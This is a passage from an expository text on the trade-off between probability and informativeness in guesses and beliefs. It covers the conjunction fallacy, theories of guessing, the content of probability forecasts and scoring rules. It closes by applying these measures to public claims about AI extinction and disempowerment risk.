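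Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the longer statement can't be more probable than the shorter one. Yet 85 percent of the students chose it. Tversky and Kahneman called this the conjunction fallacy, because it ranks a conjunction ("A and B") above one of its parts. They then tried a series of what they called "increasingly desperate manipulations" to make people see the mistake:

| Task | Participants | Favoured the conjunction |
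|---|---|---|
| Choose the more probable statement | 142 undergraduates | 85% |
| Rate the probability of each from 1 to 9 | 119 undergraduates | 82% |
| Rate each, with "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 undergraduates | 57% |
| Choose which statement to bet on, to win $10 | 60 undergraduates | 56% |
| Rate the probability of each from 1 to 9 | 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses | 36% |

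The ratings help to rule out a misreading as the explanation. Someone who has to choose between the two statements might take "bank teller" to mean "bank teller but not a feminist". A person who rates each statement separately has less reason to read it that way, but the result hardly changed.

Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people give this answer because they judge probability by resemblance. Linda seems more like a typical feminist than a typical bank teller, so "feminist bank teller" fits her better than "bank teller" alone. When they left out the sketch and said only that Linda was a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone ranked the conjunction below its parts.

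Tversky and Kahneman also considered whether people might be judging which statement is the better answer, rather than which is more probable. If a friend asks what Linda is doing these days, "she works in a bank and she's a feminist" may be the better reply, because it is much more informative and only slightly less likely to be true. They suggested that a speaker who is unsure of the truth may follow a "maxim of value" and choose the message with the highest expected value, which is its information value if true multiplied by the probability that it is true. Hempel's calculation is the same except that it includes a penalty for error. Under the maxim, "inflation will be between 6 and 9 percent" can be a better forecast than "between 3 and 12 percent".

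Tversky and Kahneman doubted that this explained their results, because they thought people were unlikely to take a request to rank statements by probability as a request to rank them by expected information. They also found the fallacy in tasks that didn't involve choosing a message. In one experiment, students chose a sequence of colours to bet on, and the experimenters would then roll a die with four green faces and two red ones 20 times. A student won $25 if her sequence came up on successive rolls, whichever sequence it was, so a more informative bet paid no more than a less informative one. One option was red-green-red-red-red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start. The longer sequence can't occur unless the shorter one does, but 65 percent of the 125 students who played for real money bet on the longer one.

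The fallacy also appeared in numerical estimates. When 147 students were asked about a health survey, 65 percent gave a higher figure for the percentage of men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for the percentage who had had a heart attack. When the question was how many of 100 men fitted each description, 25 percent made this error.

Participants' later comments give mixed evidence on whether they had deliberately chosen the more informative answer. When 24 doctors who had committed the conjunction fallacy about patients' symptoms were questioned, none defended their answers, and most seemed surprised and dismayed. If they had chosen the more informative answer deliberately, they would presumably have said so. But one student in the Linda studies replied, "I thought you only asked for my opinion." Tversky and Kahneman concluded that a preference for informative statements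 doesn't properly explain the fallacy, though it may make people more prone to it.

### Narrow and wide intervals

Estimates of quantities allow a more direct test, because an interval becomes more informative as it narrows. In 1995, the psychologist Ilan Yaniv and the statistician Dean Foster ran three studies in which participants ranked interval estimates by preference. Their paper *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* describes the choice of precision as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. People may prefer a narrow interval that just misses the truth to a wide one that contains it.

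Yaniv and Foster's model weighs error against the logarithm of the interval's width. In its simplest form, if t is the true value, m the middle of the interval and g its width, the estimate has a loss of

|t − m|/g + w ln g,

where w is the weight on informativeness and a lower loss is better. Suppose that 200 guests come to an event. One forecaster had predicted between 202 and 212, and another between 100 and 300. With w = 1, the losses are

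narrow: 7/10 + ln 10 = 0.7 + 2.3 = 3.0

wide: 0/200 + ln 200 = 0 + 5.3 = 5.3.

The narrow forecast does better, even though it is false, and this holds for any w above about 0.23. A forecast of 240 to 250 has the same width but is further from the true value. Its loss is 4.5 + 2.3 = 6.8, which is higher than the wide forecast's.

The logarithm makes this measure of informativeness related to Carnap and Bar-Hillel's inf. If all values in a range are equally probable, halving an interval halves its probability and adds 1 bit to its inf, whatever its original width. An inquirer who maximized inf alone would make her interval as narrow as possible. The error term prevents that here, because dividing a fixed error by a smaller width gives a larger penalty.

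The formula also gives a best width. Someone who expects to be wrong by e on average has an expected loss of e/g + w ln g, which is lowest when the width g equals e/w. If her errors follow a bell curve and w = 1, her best interval will contain the truth only about 31 percent of the time. For it to contain the truth 90 percent of the time, w would have to be about 0.24.

Studies often find that people give intervals too narrow for the confidence they claim, and researchers usually attribute this to overconfidence. Yaniv and Foster (1997) argued instead that researchers should judge such intervals as communication between the people who make estimates and the people who use them. A later blog post co-written by the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern makes a similar case. The argument is plausible for ordinary questions such as "How many guests will come?". It is less convincing when an experimenter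 asks for an interval that is 90 percent certain, because she has already told people how to trade accuracy against informativeness.

People who know little can be confident only in answers too vague to be useful. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) let participants choose how precisely to answer questions. They found that people often gave answers that were informative but too precise for them to be confident in, particularly when they knew little. When participants could answer "don't know", they did not have to choose between a vague answer and one they weren't confident in. Answering "don't know" has the same role as suspending judgment in Levi's theory, so an experiment without that option may make people look bolder than they are.

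### Dorst and Mandelkern's theory of guessing

Dorst and Mandelkern's *Good Guesses* (2021) starts from judgments about which guesses sound natural. In their example, Latif has to choose between four law schools, and past applicants with the same offers went to Yale (38 percent), Harvard (30), Stanford (20) and NYU (12). Someone asked where he will go can sensibly guess "Yale" or "Yale or Harvard". But "Yale, Stanford or NYU" is a strange guess, although it is more probable than "Yale or Harvard" (70 percent versus 68). "Not Yale" is also strange, although it is more probable than "Yale".

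Dorst and Mandelkern explain these judgments by giving each guess an expected value. Let P(A) be the guesser's credence in A, and let s(A) be the share of the complete answers that A rules out. The expected value of guessing A is

P(A) × J^s(A).

The number J is at least 1 and represents how much the guesser values information. A false guess is worth nothing, however much it rules out. A true guess is worth 1 if it rules out nothing, and its value approaches J as the share it rules out approaches 1.

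Suppose a fourth candidate, Voss, joins Dunn, Ortiz and Reed in the race for mayor, and a voter now has credences of 0.4 in Dunn, 0.3 in Ortiz, 0.2 in Reed and 0.1 in Voss. The table gives the values of some guesses when J is 4 and when it is 16. The last two columns give Levi's score, Q(A) − qM(A), where M is 1/4 for each candidate.

| Guess | Probability | J = 4 | J = 16 | Levi, q = 0.6 | Levi, q = 1 |
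|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dunn | 0.4 | 1.13 | **3.2** | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Dunn or Ortiz | 0.7 | **1.4** | 2.8 | 0.4 | **0.2** |
| Dunn, Ortiz or Reed | 0.9 | 1.27 | 1.8 | **0.45** | 0.15 |
| One of the four | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Ortiz | 0.3 | 0.85 | 2.4 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Dunn or Reed | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Not Dunn | 0.6 | 0.85 | 1.2 | 0.15 | −0.15 |
| Dunn and not Dunn | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

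At J = 4, the voter should guess "Dunn or Ortiz", and at J = 16 she should guess "Dunn".

The formula explains why some guesses sound wrong whatever J is. "Dunn or Reed" rules out as many candidates as "Dunn or Ortiz" but is less probable, so it always has a lower value. A good guess never includes one candidate while leaving out a more probable one. Irrelevant additions lower a guess's value for a similar reason. "Dunn, and it will rain on Tuesday" rules out the same three candidates as "Dunn" but is less likely to be true.

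A good guess can be any length, though. Dropping the least probable remaining candidate multiplies the value of a true guess by J^(1/4) but lowers the probability of being right. Going from four candidates to three divides that probability by 1/0.9, or 1.11, going from three to two divides it by 1.29, and going from two to one divides it by 1.75. The voter should keep dropping candidates as long as J^(1/4) is larger than the next divisor. Since the divisors rise at each step, every length is best for some range of J. "Dunn" is best when J is above 1.75⁴, or about 9.4.

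Dorst and Mandelkern also notice that some guesses of a permitted length sound odd. If Yale and Harvard each had a 40 percent chance, and Stanford and NYU each had 10 percent, "Yale, Harvard or Stanford" would be a peculiar guess, because Stanford is no more likely than NYU. They suggest that people tend to choose a J at which one guess scores clearly higher than the others. "Yale or Harvard" can score 1.33 times as much as the next best guess, while "Yale, Harvard or Stanford" always ties with "Yale, Harvard or NYU".

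### Multiplying or adding

Dorst and Mandelkern name Levi as their closest predecessor. With equal M, his rule, like theirs, measures information by the share of complete answers ruled out and favours the more probable candidates. But Levi adds information and probability, whereas Dorst and Mandelkern multiply them. Under Levi's rule, the voter should reject Ortiz if and only if her credence that Ortiz will win is below q/4. Since q can't exceed 1, one application of the rule never leads her to reject a candidate to whom she gives a credence of 0.3. Under the multiplicative formula, her decision depends on what proportion of her remaining probability she would lose by rejecting a candidate, and J has no upper limit. She can therefore always make J high enough to name a single winner, however improbable.

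The difference is clearest when the evidence favours no answer over the others. Before the toss of a fair coin, Levi's inquirer suspends judgment, while Dorst and Mandelkern allow a person to guess heads. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets, Levi's inquirer again suspends judgment, while the multiplicative formula with J = 3 gives its highest value to a guess that the winner is one of 910 tickets, whichever 90 are left out. Leaving out an arbitrary 90 tickets is harmless in a guess, but it would be a bad way to choose premises for further reasoning, which Levi wanted a rule of acceptance to provide.

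The formulas also rank the losing options differently. Levi's score is always 0 for a contradiction but can be negative for a possible answer, so in the table "Dunn and not Dunn" outranks "not Dunn" at q = 1. The difference matters to Dorst and Mandelkern, who use the rankings of poor guesses to explain the Linda experiment, but not to someone who only wants the best option.

### Linda as a guess

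Linda may or may not be a bank teller and may or may not be a feminist, which gives four complete answers. "Bank teller" rules out two of them and "feminist bank teller" rules out three. The conjunction is therefore the better guess when

P(feminist, given bank teller) × J^(1/4) > 1.

If that probability is 0.8, J has to be above 2.44, far less than the 10.25 needed to make "Yale" the best guess about Latif. Levi had suggested that his theory could also explain the fallacy. If the probability that Linda is a bank teller is 0.1 and the probability that she is a feminist bank teller is 0.08, his formula ranks the conjunction higher once q exceeds 0.08. But once q exceeds 0.32, it ranks "Linda is a bank teller and is not a bank teller" above both.

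Dorst and Mandelkern predict that the fallacy becomes more common as the added detail becomes more probable. They cite an experiment by Katya Tentori and Vincenzo Crupi about a man called Mark and a lottery with 100 tickets. The more tickets Mark held, the more often people ranked "Mark is a scientist and will win the lottery" above "Mark is a scientist". The prediction also explains what happened when Tversky and Kahneman left out the sketch of Linda. If a bank teller about whom nothing else is known has a 0.2 probability of being an active feminist, J would have to exceed 625.

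Resemblance can explain the fallacy equally well when there is no sketch, but it explains the fallacy less easily when the events are unrelated. In another study that Dorst and Mandelkern cite, 56 percent of people committed the fallacy about a conjunction of two probable events, a governor's success in raising a state income tax and an actress's Academy Award.

This account still has trouble explaining the bets. Dorst and Mandelkern accept that people who bet on a conjunction are making a mistake. They propose that the mind calculates probabilities to assess guesses, but that people have little practice in separating the probability of an answer from its quality as a guess. This explains how the mistake could arise, but it means giving up the simpler claim that participants merely misunderstood the question. It also brings the account close to Tversky and Kahneman's own remark that a taste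 for informative statements may make people more prone to the fallacy.

Other explanations of the conjunction fallacy have not been ruled out. In *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates*, Costello and Watts (2017) hold that people reason by the rules of probability but with random noise. They aim to explain why the fallacy is very rare for some events and occurs at rates of 80 percent or more for others. Dorst and Mandelkern allow that noise, resemblance and informativeness could all contribute.

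### Objections and later theories

The formula has the same weakness as the toy rule that counted winners, because s(A) depends on the number of complete answers. Suppose the voter divides Reed's victory into a narrow win and a landslide, with a credence of 0.1 in each, so that there are now five complete answers. At J = 16, the score for "Dunn" falls to 3.68, while "Dunn or Ortiz" scores 3.69, so her best guess changes even though she has learned nothing.

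Dorst and Mandelkern count a similar effect in favour of their theory. They expect that more people would say "Yale or Harvard" instead of "Yale" if 32 schools with a chance of about 1 percent each replaced Stanford and NYU. This is a fair defence of a theory about how people guess, because the prediction is testable, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know which guess her evidence supports.

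In *Good Guesses as Accuracy-Specificity Tradeoffs*, the philosopher Mattias Skipper accepts that good guesses balance accuracy against specificity, but argues that this way of calculating the balance violates some plausible constraints on good guesses. He replaces the formula with another. Linnemann and Azhar (2024) raise a different problem. Dorst and Mandelkern's theory describes which guesses a person may make with the credences she has, but her credences may change, and a permissible guess can turn out to be a poor one. If the voter's polls came from one street, "Dunn" might be the right guess for her to make but a poor guess about the election.

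Tadeg Quillien, Neil Bramley and Christopher Lucas proposed a different aim for guessing. In *Lossy encoding of distributions in judgment under uncertainty* (2025), they treat a guess as a compressed summary of everything the speaker thinks probable, much as a small image file keeps the main features of a photograph. They report that models based on this idea accurately predicted how people made and interpreted guesses in four experiments.

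A toy version shows how compression could replace a separate reward for information. Suppose that a listener who hears a guess divides her credence equally among the candidates it names. The speaker wants the listener's credences to be as close as possible to her own, and measures the gap by adding up the squared differences. With credences of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the gaps are

- "Dunn": 0.50
- "Dunn or Ortiz": 0.10
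- "Dunn, Ortiz or Reed": 0.033
- "one of the four": 0.05
- "Dunn, Reed or Voss": 0.167

The vacuous answer isn't the best, and the guess that leaves out Ortiz does badly, even though the calculation includes no reward for ruling candidates out. The speaker also has no J to choose, so the theory has one fewer free parameter, but it needs an assumption about what listeners do with a guess.

### Whether believing is guessing

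The philosopher Ben Holguín has proposed that believing something, relative to a question, means having a best guess about that question that entails it. Dorst and Mandelkern find this promising because people use "think" and "believe" much as the theory of guessing suggests. It is natural to say "I don't know if it'll rain, but I think it will", and a person can think that Latif will go to Yale without thinking it more likely than not.

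This makes belief much weaker than acceptance in Hempel's or Levi's sense. Levi's inquirer is certain of what she accepts, whereas a person who has made a guess can make plans based on it, such as looking at flats near Yale, while remembering that Latif may go elsewhere. Dorst and Mandelkern leave room for a stronger attitude alongside ordinary belief. If there are two attitudes, how people guess is weak evidence of what they should accept.

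The trade-off also disappears when a question has only two possible replies. In *Guesswork*, Horowitz (2026) considers forced choices between two propositions, where the sole aim is to choose a true one. Someone who is 75 percent confident that the way home is to the left should guess "left". Horowitz then defines credences as accurate to the extent that they permit true guesses of this kind. She sets informativeness aside and leaves whether guessing is the same as full belief for a later chapter.

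### Accuracy without content

Dorst had earlier defended a theory of belief in which content need play no part. Dorst, in *Lockeans Maximize Expected Accuracy*, gives true beliefs a value T, false ones a negative value F and suspension 0, and adds up the values of all a person's beliefs. She maximises her expected accuracy by believing everything whose probability is above

−F/(T − F)

and nothing whose probability is below it. This is c/(1 + c), the threshold for weighing James's two laws, with −F/T as the cost c. If T is 1 and F is −2, it is 2/3. Philosophers call the view that belief requires only sufficient confidence the Lockean thesis, after John Locke.

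With this threshold, the voter should believe that Ortiz loses, that Reed loses and that Voss loses, but not that Dunn wins, which has a probability of only 0.4. Levi objected to thresholds because they let people believe the premises of an argument without believing its conclusion. Dorst accepts this result, along with the belief that any given lottery ticket will lose. He thinks a theory that starts from accuracy should not require in advance that people believe whatever follows from their beliefs. He says this requirement is the only reason Hempel, Levi and Maher did not arrive at a threshold.

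A single threshold fits ordinary speech badly, as Dorst shows with another lottery. Steve holds 480 of 1,000 tickets, and 520 other people hold one each. If asked who will win, most of us would say we think Steve will, although he will probably lose. Dorst therefore lets T and F vary with the proposition and the context. Asking "Who will win?" reduces the penalty for a wrong answer of the form "x will win". If F for such answers changes from −2 to −0.923, the threshold falls to 0.48 and "Steve will win" meets it. If one other person held the remaining 520 tickets, the threshold would only need to fall to 0.52, and we would name her instead.

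Content can still affect the thresholds if these values vary between statements. If the value of a true belief is its content and every false belief is equally bad, more informative statements have lower thresholds. But Dorst's argument doesn't require the values to be set that way, and with fixed values the voter never has to consider how informative a statement is.

She can ignore content because she may hold as many beliefs as she likes. She can believe both that one of the four candidates will win and that Voss will lose, so a safe belief never takes the place of an informative one. Levi's inquirer and Dorst and Mandelkern's guesser must each give exactly one answer to a question, so answering "one of the four" prevents them from giving a more informative answer.

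## Whether a statement of probability has content

Guesses such as "Dunn or Ortiz" and "feminist bank teller" rule something out. The forecast "there is a 10% chance of rain tomorrow" seems to rule out nothing, since neither a wet day nor a dry one would prove it wrong. In a language that describes only tomorrow's weather, the two state descriptions are "rain" and "no rain". The forecast leaves both open, so Carnap and Bar-Hillel's measures, cont and inf, are zero for it, as they are for "it will rain or it will not".

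Yet forecasts of a 10% and a 90% chance of rain seem to conflict, and a listener who trusts the forecaster may leave her umbrella at home after the first and take it after the second. Denying that forecasts have content also creates a problem for rules of acceptance. Under Hempel's formula, accepting a statement with no content has a utility of 0, so nobody would gain anything by accepting a forecast. Jeffrey wanted scientists to report probabilities instead of accepting hypotheses, which would be strange advice if such reports had no content.

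The forecast can be translated into a frequency, which Carnap and Bar-Hillel's languages can express, but this changes its meaning. For ten days with weather conditions like tomorrow's, the statement "It rains on exactly one of the ten" is true in 10 of the 1,024 state descriptions, so it has a cont of 0.990 and an inf of 6.7 bits. If each day has an independent 10% chance of rain, the probability of exactly one rainy day is only 0.39, so the frequency statement would probably be false even though the forecaster was right about the chance.

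### Probability as a fact about the world

The forecaster may be describing an objective chance, a feature of the world that does not depend on anyone's opinion. The chance that a coin lands heads, for example, depends on the coin and how someone tosses it. To measure the content of such a claim, one can enlarge the language so that a complete possibility specifies the chance of rain as well as the weather. If the chance must be a whole percentage from 0 to 100, it has 101 possible values. With equal weights, claims about it have these amounts of content:

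| Claim about the chance of rain | Values left open | cont | inf (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| exactly 10% | 1 | 100/101 ≈ 0.990 | 6.66 |
| from 5% to 15% | 11 | 0.891 | 3.20 |
| from 1% to 50% | 50 | 0.505 | 1.01 |
| at least 1% | 100 | 0.010 | 0.01 |

"Exactly 10%" and "exactly 90%" now exclude each other, as they should. But if each value's weight is divided between rain and no rain in proportion to the chance, "it will rain" has only 1 bit of information in this language. "The chance is exactly 10%" therefore has more than six times as much information as "it will rain", although most people would rather know whether it will rain.

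Levi's rule can handle claims about chance once an inquirer chooses the 101 values as her partition. Suppose she divides a credence of 0.9 equally among the 21 values from 0% to 20%, and the other 0.1 equally among the remaining 80, which get 0.00125 each. If M is equal for all 101 values and her boldness is q = 0.5, she rejects every value with a credence below 0.5/101, or about 0.005. She therefore accepts that the chance of rain is at most 20%.

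The content of these claims depends heavily on the scale. Suppose a second inquirer thinks in orders of magnitude and gives equal weights to chances of 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%. For her, "at most 1%" leaves open three of the five values and has a cont of 0.4, but on the scale of whole percentages it leaves open only 0% and 1% and has a cont of 0.98. There is also no way to check a chance directly afterwards, as a caterer can count her guests to see whether an interval contained the true number.

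Some statements of probability do not concern chances. *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?* (Lennertz, 2025) gives the example of Amy, who is 50% confident that a package was delivered. Amy knows that the delivery has either happened or not, and that its chance is therefore now 0% or 100%. Her confidence is not a belief about a frequency either, since there may be no relevant series of packages. Nor is it a belief about her own mind, since it concerns the package.

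Lennertz suggests that Amy's confidence is a thought about evidential probability, the degree to which a body of evidence supports a statement. One could also give this quantity 101 values, and "my evidence supports delivery to degree 0.5" would then have content. But forecasters often have different evidence. If one says the chance of rain is 75% because of her satellite images and another says 25% because of his barometer, both could be right about what their own evidence supports. They would then not be contradicting each other, although they seem to disagree. Lennertz notes that defenders of the view have proposed several solutions.

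### How far a forecast moves a listener

A second approach measures how much a forecast changes a listener's credences. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, points out that evidence may move someone's credence from 50% to 49% or 51%, which is a real change even if she gains no new full belief. Such changes can eventually add up to a full belief.

Kullback and Leibler (1951), in *On information and sufficiency*, generalised Shannon's definition of information. Statisticians use their measure, now called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, to quantify how much one probability distribution differs from another. If a listener's credence in rain moves from a to b, the divergence is

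b log₂(b/a) + (1 − b) log₂[(1 − b)/(1 − a)].

For a listener who moves from 50% to 10%, this is

0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) + 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) = −0.232 + 0.763 = 0.531 bits.

The web page *Kullback Leibler Distance (KL)* interprets the divergence as the expected extra length of messages when a code is designed for the wrong probabilities. If rain has a probability of 10%, a code designed for 50% wastes an average of 0.53 bits per day, at least when it encodes long runs of days together. The measure is not symmetric, since a code designed for 10% wastes an average of 0.74 bits per day when the probability is 50%.

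The British statistician Dennis Lindley used Shannon's work to measure what an experiment is worth to someone who wants knowledge, not a decision. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, made the measure depend on what the experimenter knows beforehand. For a given result, it is her entropy (the information she expects from learning the answer) before the result minus her entropy after it. The following table applies both measures to listeners who adopt the forecast of 10%:

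| Listener's credence in rain beforehand | Kullback–Leibler (bits) | Lindley (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.54 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 20% | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.21 | −0.39 |

A listener who already put the chance of rain at 10% learns nothing about the rain by either measure. The two measures agree for a listener who starts at 50% but differ sharply for one who moves from 90% to 10%. The divergence is large because she has reversed her opinion, but Lindley's measure is zero because she is exactly as certain as before. For a listener who moves from 1% to 10%, Lindley's measure is negative because she has become less certain.

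The two measures have the same average over all the forecasts a listener might hear, if her current credence equals the average credence she expects to have afterwards. Suppose her credence is 20%, and she expects to hear "10%" with probability 0.8 and "60%" with probability 0.2. Both measures then average 0.153 bits. The choice of measure therefore does not affect which forecast she should pay to hear, but it does affect how much she counts as having learned from a particular one.

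This approach also applies to the chance itself. A listener who begins with equal credence in all 101 chances has a credence of 50% in rain. If she learns that the chance is exactly 10%, her credences about the chance change by 6.66 bits, the same as the inf of the claim, but her credence in rain changes by only 0.53 bits.

Neither measure depends on whether the forecast was accurate. Duersch and Catanach (2019), in *Generalizing Information to the Evolution of Rational Belief*, illustrate this with a program that recognises handwritten digits. For one image, the program moved from equal probabilities for all ten digits to 95% for "0", a divergence of 3.02 bits. They had deliberately mislabelled the image "3", and the divergence stayed at 3.02 bits when they corrected the label to "0".

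They propose averaging the change with the best-justified probabilities now available, instead of the program's own. Once someone knows the right digit, the information in the prediction is the logarithm of a ratio: the probability the program gave that digit divided by the probability it started with. This comes to 3.25 bits if the digit is "0" and −7.11 bits if it is "3". By the same calculation, a listener who lowered their probability of rain from 50% to 10% gained 0.85 bits if the day is dry and lost 2.32 bits if it rains.

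### Levi's argument that credences are neither true nor false

Levi rejected the assumption that a credence makes a claim at all. In his view, a credence of 0.1 in rain is neither true nor false. It helps a person calculate the expected utility of taking an umbrella, but she cannot accept it as true. His argument, which Olsson quotes, runs as follows:

1. Suppose that having a credence of r in rain means fully believing that the objective probability of rain is r.
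2. Someone is undecided whether this objective probability is 0.4 or 0.6. She has a credence of y in 0.4 and 1 − y in 0.6, and neither credence is 0.
3. Her credence in rain is then 0.4y + 0.6(1 − y), which lies strictly between 0.4 and 0.6. If y is 0.5, for example, it is 0.5.
4. By the first step, she must fully believe that the objective probability is 0.5. But she was undecided between 0.4 and 0.6, so she cannot also be certain that it is neither.

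(As Olsson prints the passage, the conclusion concerns the "degree of credence", but the argument requires the objective probability.) Levi holds that people must always be able to suspend judgment between rival claims, so he gives up the supposition in the first step.

The third step depends on a principle of direct inference, which derives credences from beliefs about chance. Levi (2007), in *Probability Logic and Logical Probability*, acknowledges that such principles are controversial, but it is hard to see what other value a single credence in rain should have here. The argument therefore succeeds against the view that every credence is a full belief about chance. But a credence may still have a truth value, since it might be a belief about something else, such as evidential probability. Someone undecided between chances of 0.4 and 0.6 can consistently believe that her evidence supports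 rain to degree 0.5.

An example by the philosopher Jason Konek extends the argument to evidential probability. A mathematician tells Amy that her package was delivered if and only if a certain mathematical statement is true. An ideal reasoner could work out whether the statement is true, so Amy's evidence settles whether the package was delivered, but she cannot work it out herself. She knows that the evidential probability of delivery is either 0 or 1, yet a credence near 0.5 seems reasonable for her.

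Lennertz replies that Amy can treat the probability as 50% when deciding what to do, without being committed to the claim that it is 50%. He calls this acceptance, but he means something much weaker than Levi does. He can still hold that Amy's thought is about evidential probability. But if she is not committed to "the probability is 50%", she cannot use it as an established premise in further inquiry, which is what matters for a rule of acceptance.

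On Levi's view, a listener cannot add a forecaster's 10% credence in rain to the things she accepts, because a credence is neither true nor false. She can accept claims that are true or false, such as that the forecaster announced 10% or that the chance of rain is 10%, and her own credence in rain may change as a result. Levi holds that a person can coherently change her credences only by changing her full beliefs or the rule by which she derives credences from them. Levi's view supports Jeffrey's reply to Rudner that scientists can have credences without accepting hypotheses about probability.

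To explain what it is to be in doubt about which credence to have, Levi proposed that a person may have a set of permissible credences instead of a single one. If she is in doubt between 0.4 and 0.6, the set contains both numbers and every number between them. In *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment* (1985), Levi warns against reading such a set as a list of hypotheses about which credence is correct.

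He illustrates the difference with an example from Daniel Ellsberg. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone may prefer to bet $100 on red rather than on black, but also on "black or yellow" rather than on "red or yellow". No single credence in black can justify both preferences, because the first requires it to be below 1/3 and the second above 1/3. If every credence in black from 0 to 2/3 is permissible, each bet is the better of its pair according to at least one of them, so Levi allows her to make both choices.

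A forecaster who says "from 1% to 50%" may therefore be making a claim about chance, which has a cont of 0.505. The forecaster may instead be giving a set of permissible credences, which has no content in Carnap and Bar-Hillel's sense, however narrow the set is.

### Scoring forecasters after the event

Credences that are neither true nor false can still do better or worse once the outcome is known. The logarithmic score of a forecast is −log₂ of the probability it gave to what happened, so a lower score is better. Duersch and Catanach call the same quantity residual information, the information that the forecast left for the outcome to supply. Suppose that Anna forecasts a 10% chance of rain and Ben forecasts 40%:

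| Outcome | Anna's score | Ben's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rain | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.58 in Anna's favour |
| Rain | 3.32 | 1.32 | 2 in Ben's favour |

The score gives forecasters a reason to state their real credences. If Anna's credence in rain is 10%, she expects a penalty of 0.469 if she says 10%, 0.499 if she says 5%, and 0.522 if she says 20%. A forecaster who says 0% gets no penalty if the day is dry but an infinite penalty if it rains.

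A single day is weak evidence about whose forecast was right. Suppose the chance of rain is either 10%, as Anna forecast, or 40%, as Ben forecast, and an observer thinks the two equally likely. A dry day has a probability of 0.9 if Anna is right and 0.6 if Ben is right. The ratio is only 1.5 to 1, so a dry day raises the observer's credence that Anna is right from 0.5 to just 0.6. Even if Ben is right, there is a 60% chance that the day will be dry and Anna will get the better score.

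The logarithm of this ratio, 0.58 bits, is the difference between their scores on a dry day. *Reference posterior distributions* calls such a logarithm the information an observation gives for discriminating between two hypotheses, and explains that Kullback and Leibler's measure is its mean. If Anna is right, the mean is 0.33 bits per day. Over 20 independent days with the same forecasts, two of them wet, her advantage grows to 6.5 bits. The ratio is then about 92 to 1, and the observer's credence that Anna is right rises to 0.99.

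Nobody can repeat a single event in this way. An observer can compare the forecasters' records on other questions, but a good record on rain may not carry over to a different subject. When both forecasts are low and the event doesn't happen, the outcome is even weaker evidence for one forecaster over the other. If one gives rain a 10% chance and the other gives it 1%, a dry day favours the second by only 1.1 to 1, or 0.14 bits, whereas rain would favour the first by 10 to 1.

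Suppose a third forecaster, Carla, says "from 1% to 50%". If she and Anna are both describing a chance, Anna's claim has more content and entails Carla's. If they are expressing credences, neither has made a claim about the weather that could be more or less informative, but a farmer can still ask how each would act on her credence. To compare how much the two forecasts change his own credence, the farmer has to know what it was beforehand and turn Carla's range into a single credence. After a dry day, Anna's score is 0.15 bits, while Carla's could be from 0.01 to 1 bit, depending on which number in her range the scorer uses.

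## 2025–2026: Comparing rival claims about AI catastrophe

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the artificial intelligence company Anthropic, put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). If that figure is his credence, it rules out no future, just as a 10 percent forecast of rain rules out no kind of weather. But the claim "AI will cause human extinction by 2036" rules out every future in which humans survive past 2036. Many other claims in the public argument about AI also rule out some futures, and they differ in how much they rule out as well as in how probable they are.

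### Four claims

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two researchers who have long warned about AI, state their thesis in the title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). "It" is a superintelligence, an AI smarter and more capable than humans. The full thesis, quoted in Lawfare, is that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligence using "anything remotely like current techniques" and relying on something like the present understanding of AI. A reviewer in *Book Review* stresses that Yudkowsky and Soares mean this literally. The thesis leaves open whether anyone will build a superintelligence.

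In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) predicted that superhuman AI would change the world more over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution did. In their dated scenario, AI systems begin to automate AI research in 2027, which leads to rapid growth in what AI can do and an arms race between the United States and China. Eli Lifland, one of the five authors, said in an interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that it is valuable to work out a specific hypothesis in detail even if it is unlikely. Hempel and Levi tried to calculate this trade-off between how probable a claim is and how much it says.

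Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, reject the picture of AI as a separate and potentially superintelligent species. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They present their claim as a description of AI today, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription about how to treat AI. Only the description and the prediction can be true or false, so the prescription has no content in Carnap and Bar-Hillel's sense.

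The fourth claim, "AI will cause some catastrophe this century", is the vaguest. It leaves open what AI does, how many people die and whether the survivors recover.

### Four outcomes

A numerical comparison needs a list of possibilities that all sides can use. Suppose the question is "What is the worst thing AI will have done to humanity by 2100?", with four complete answers:

- no AI catastrophe
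- catastrophe only, in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years but the survivors recover and remain in control
- permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose control of their future for good
- extinction

These outcomes don't always occur in sequence. Under the classification in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a severe catastrophe may leave recovery possible, and people could permanently lose control without any sudden disaster. The four answers exclude one another only because the question asks for the worst outcome. If AI kills a fifth of humanity and then takes over, the answer is disempowerment. The classification lists the permanent loss of civilisation separately, but that loss can go under disempowerment in the list above, since the survivors could no longer rebuild what they had lost.

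If "some catastrophe" means any of the last three outcomes, and each outcome has a weight of 1/4, the claims have these amounts of content:

| Claim | Outcomes left open | cont | inf (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI catastrophe | 1 | 0.75 | 2 |
| Extinction | 1 | 0.75 | 2 |
| Disempowerment or extinction | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Some catastrophe | 3 | 0.25 | 0.415 |
| No extinction | 3 | 0.25 | 0.415 |

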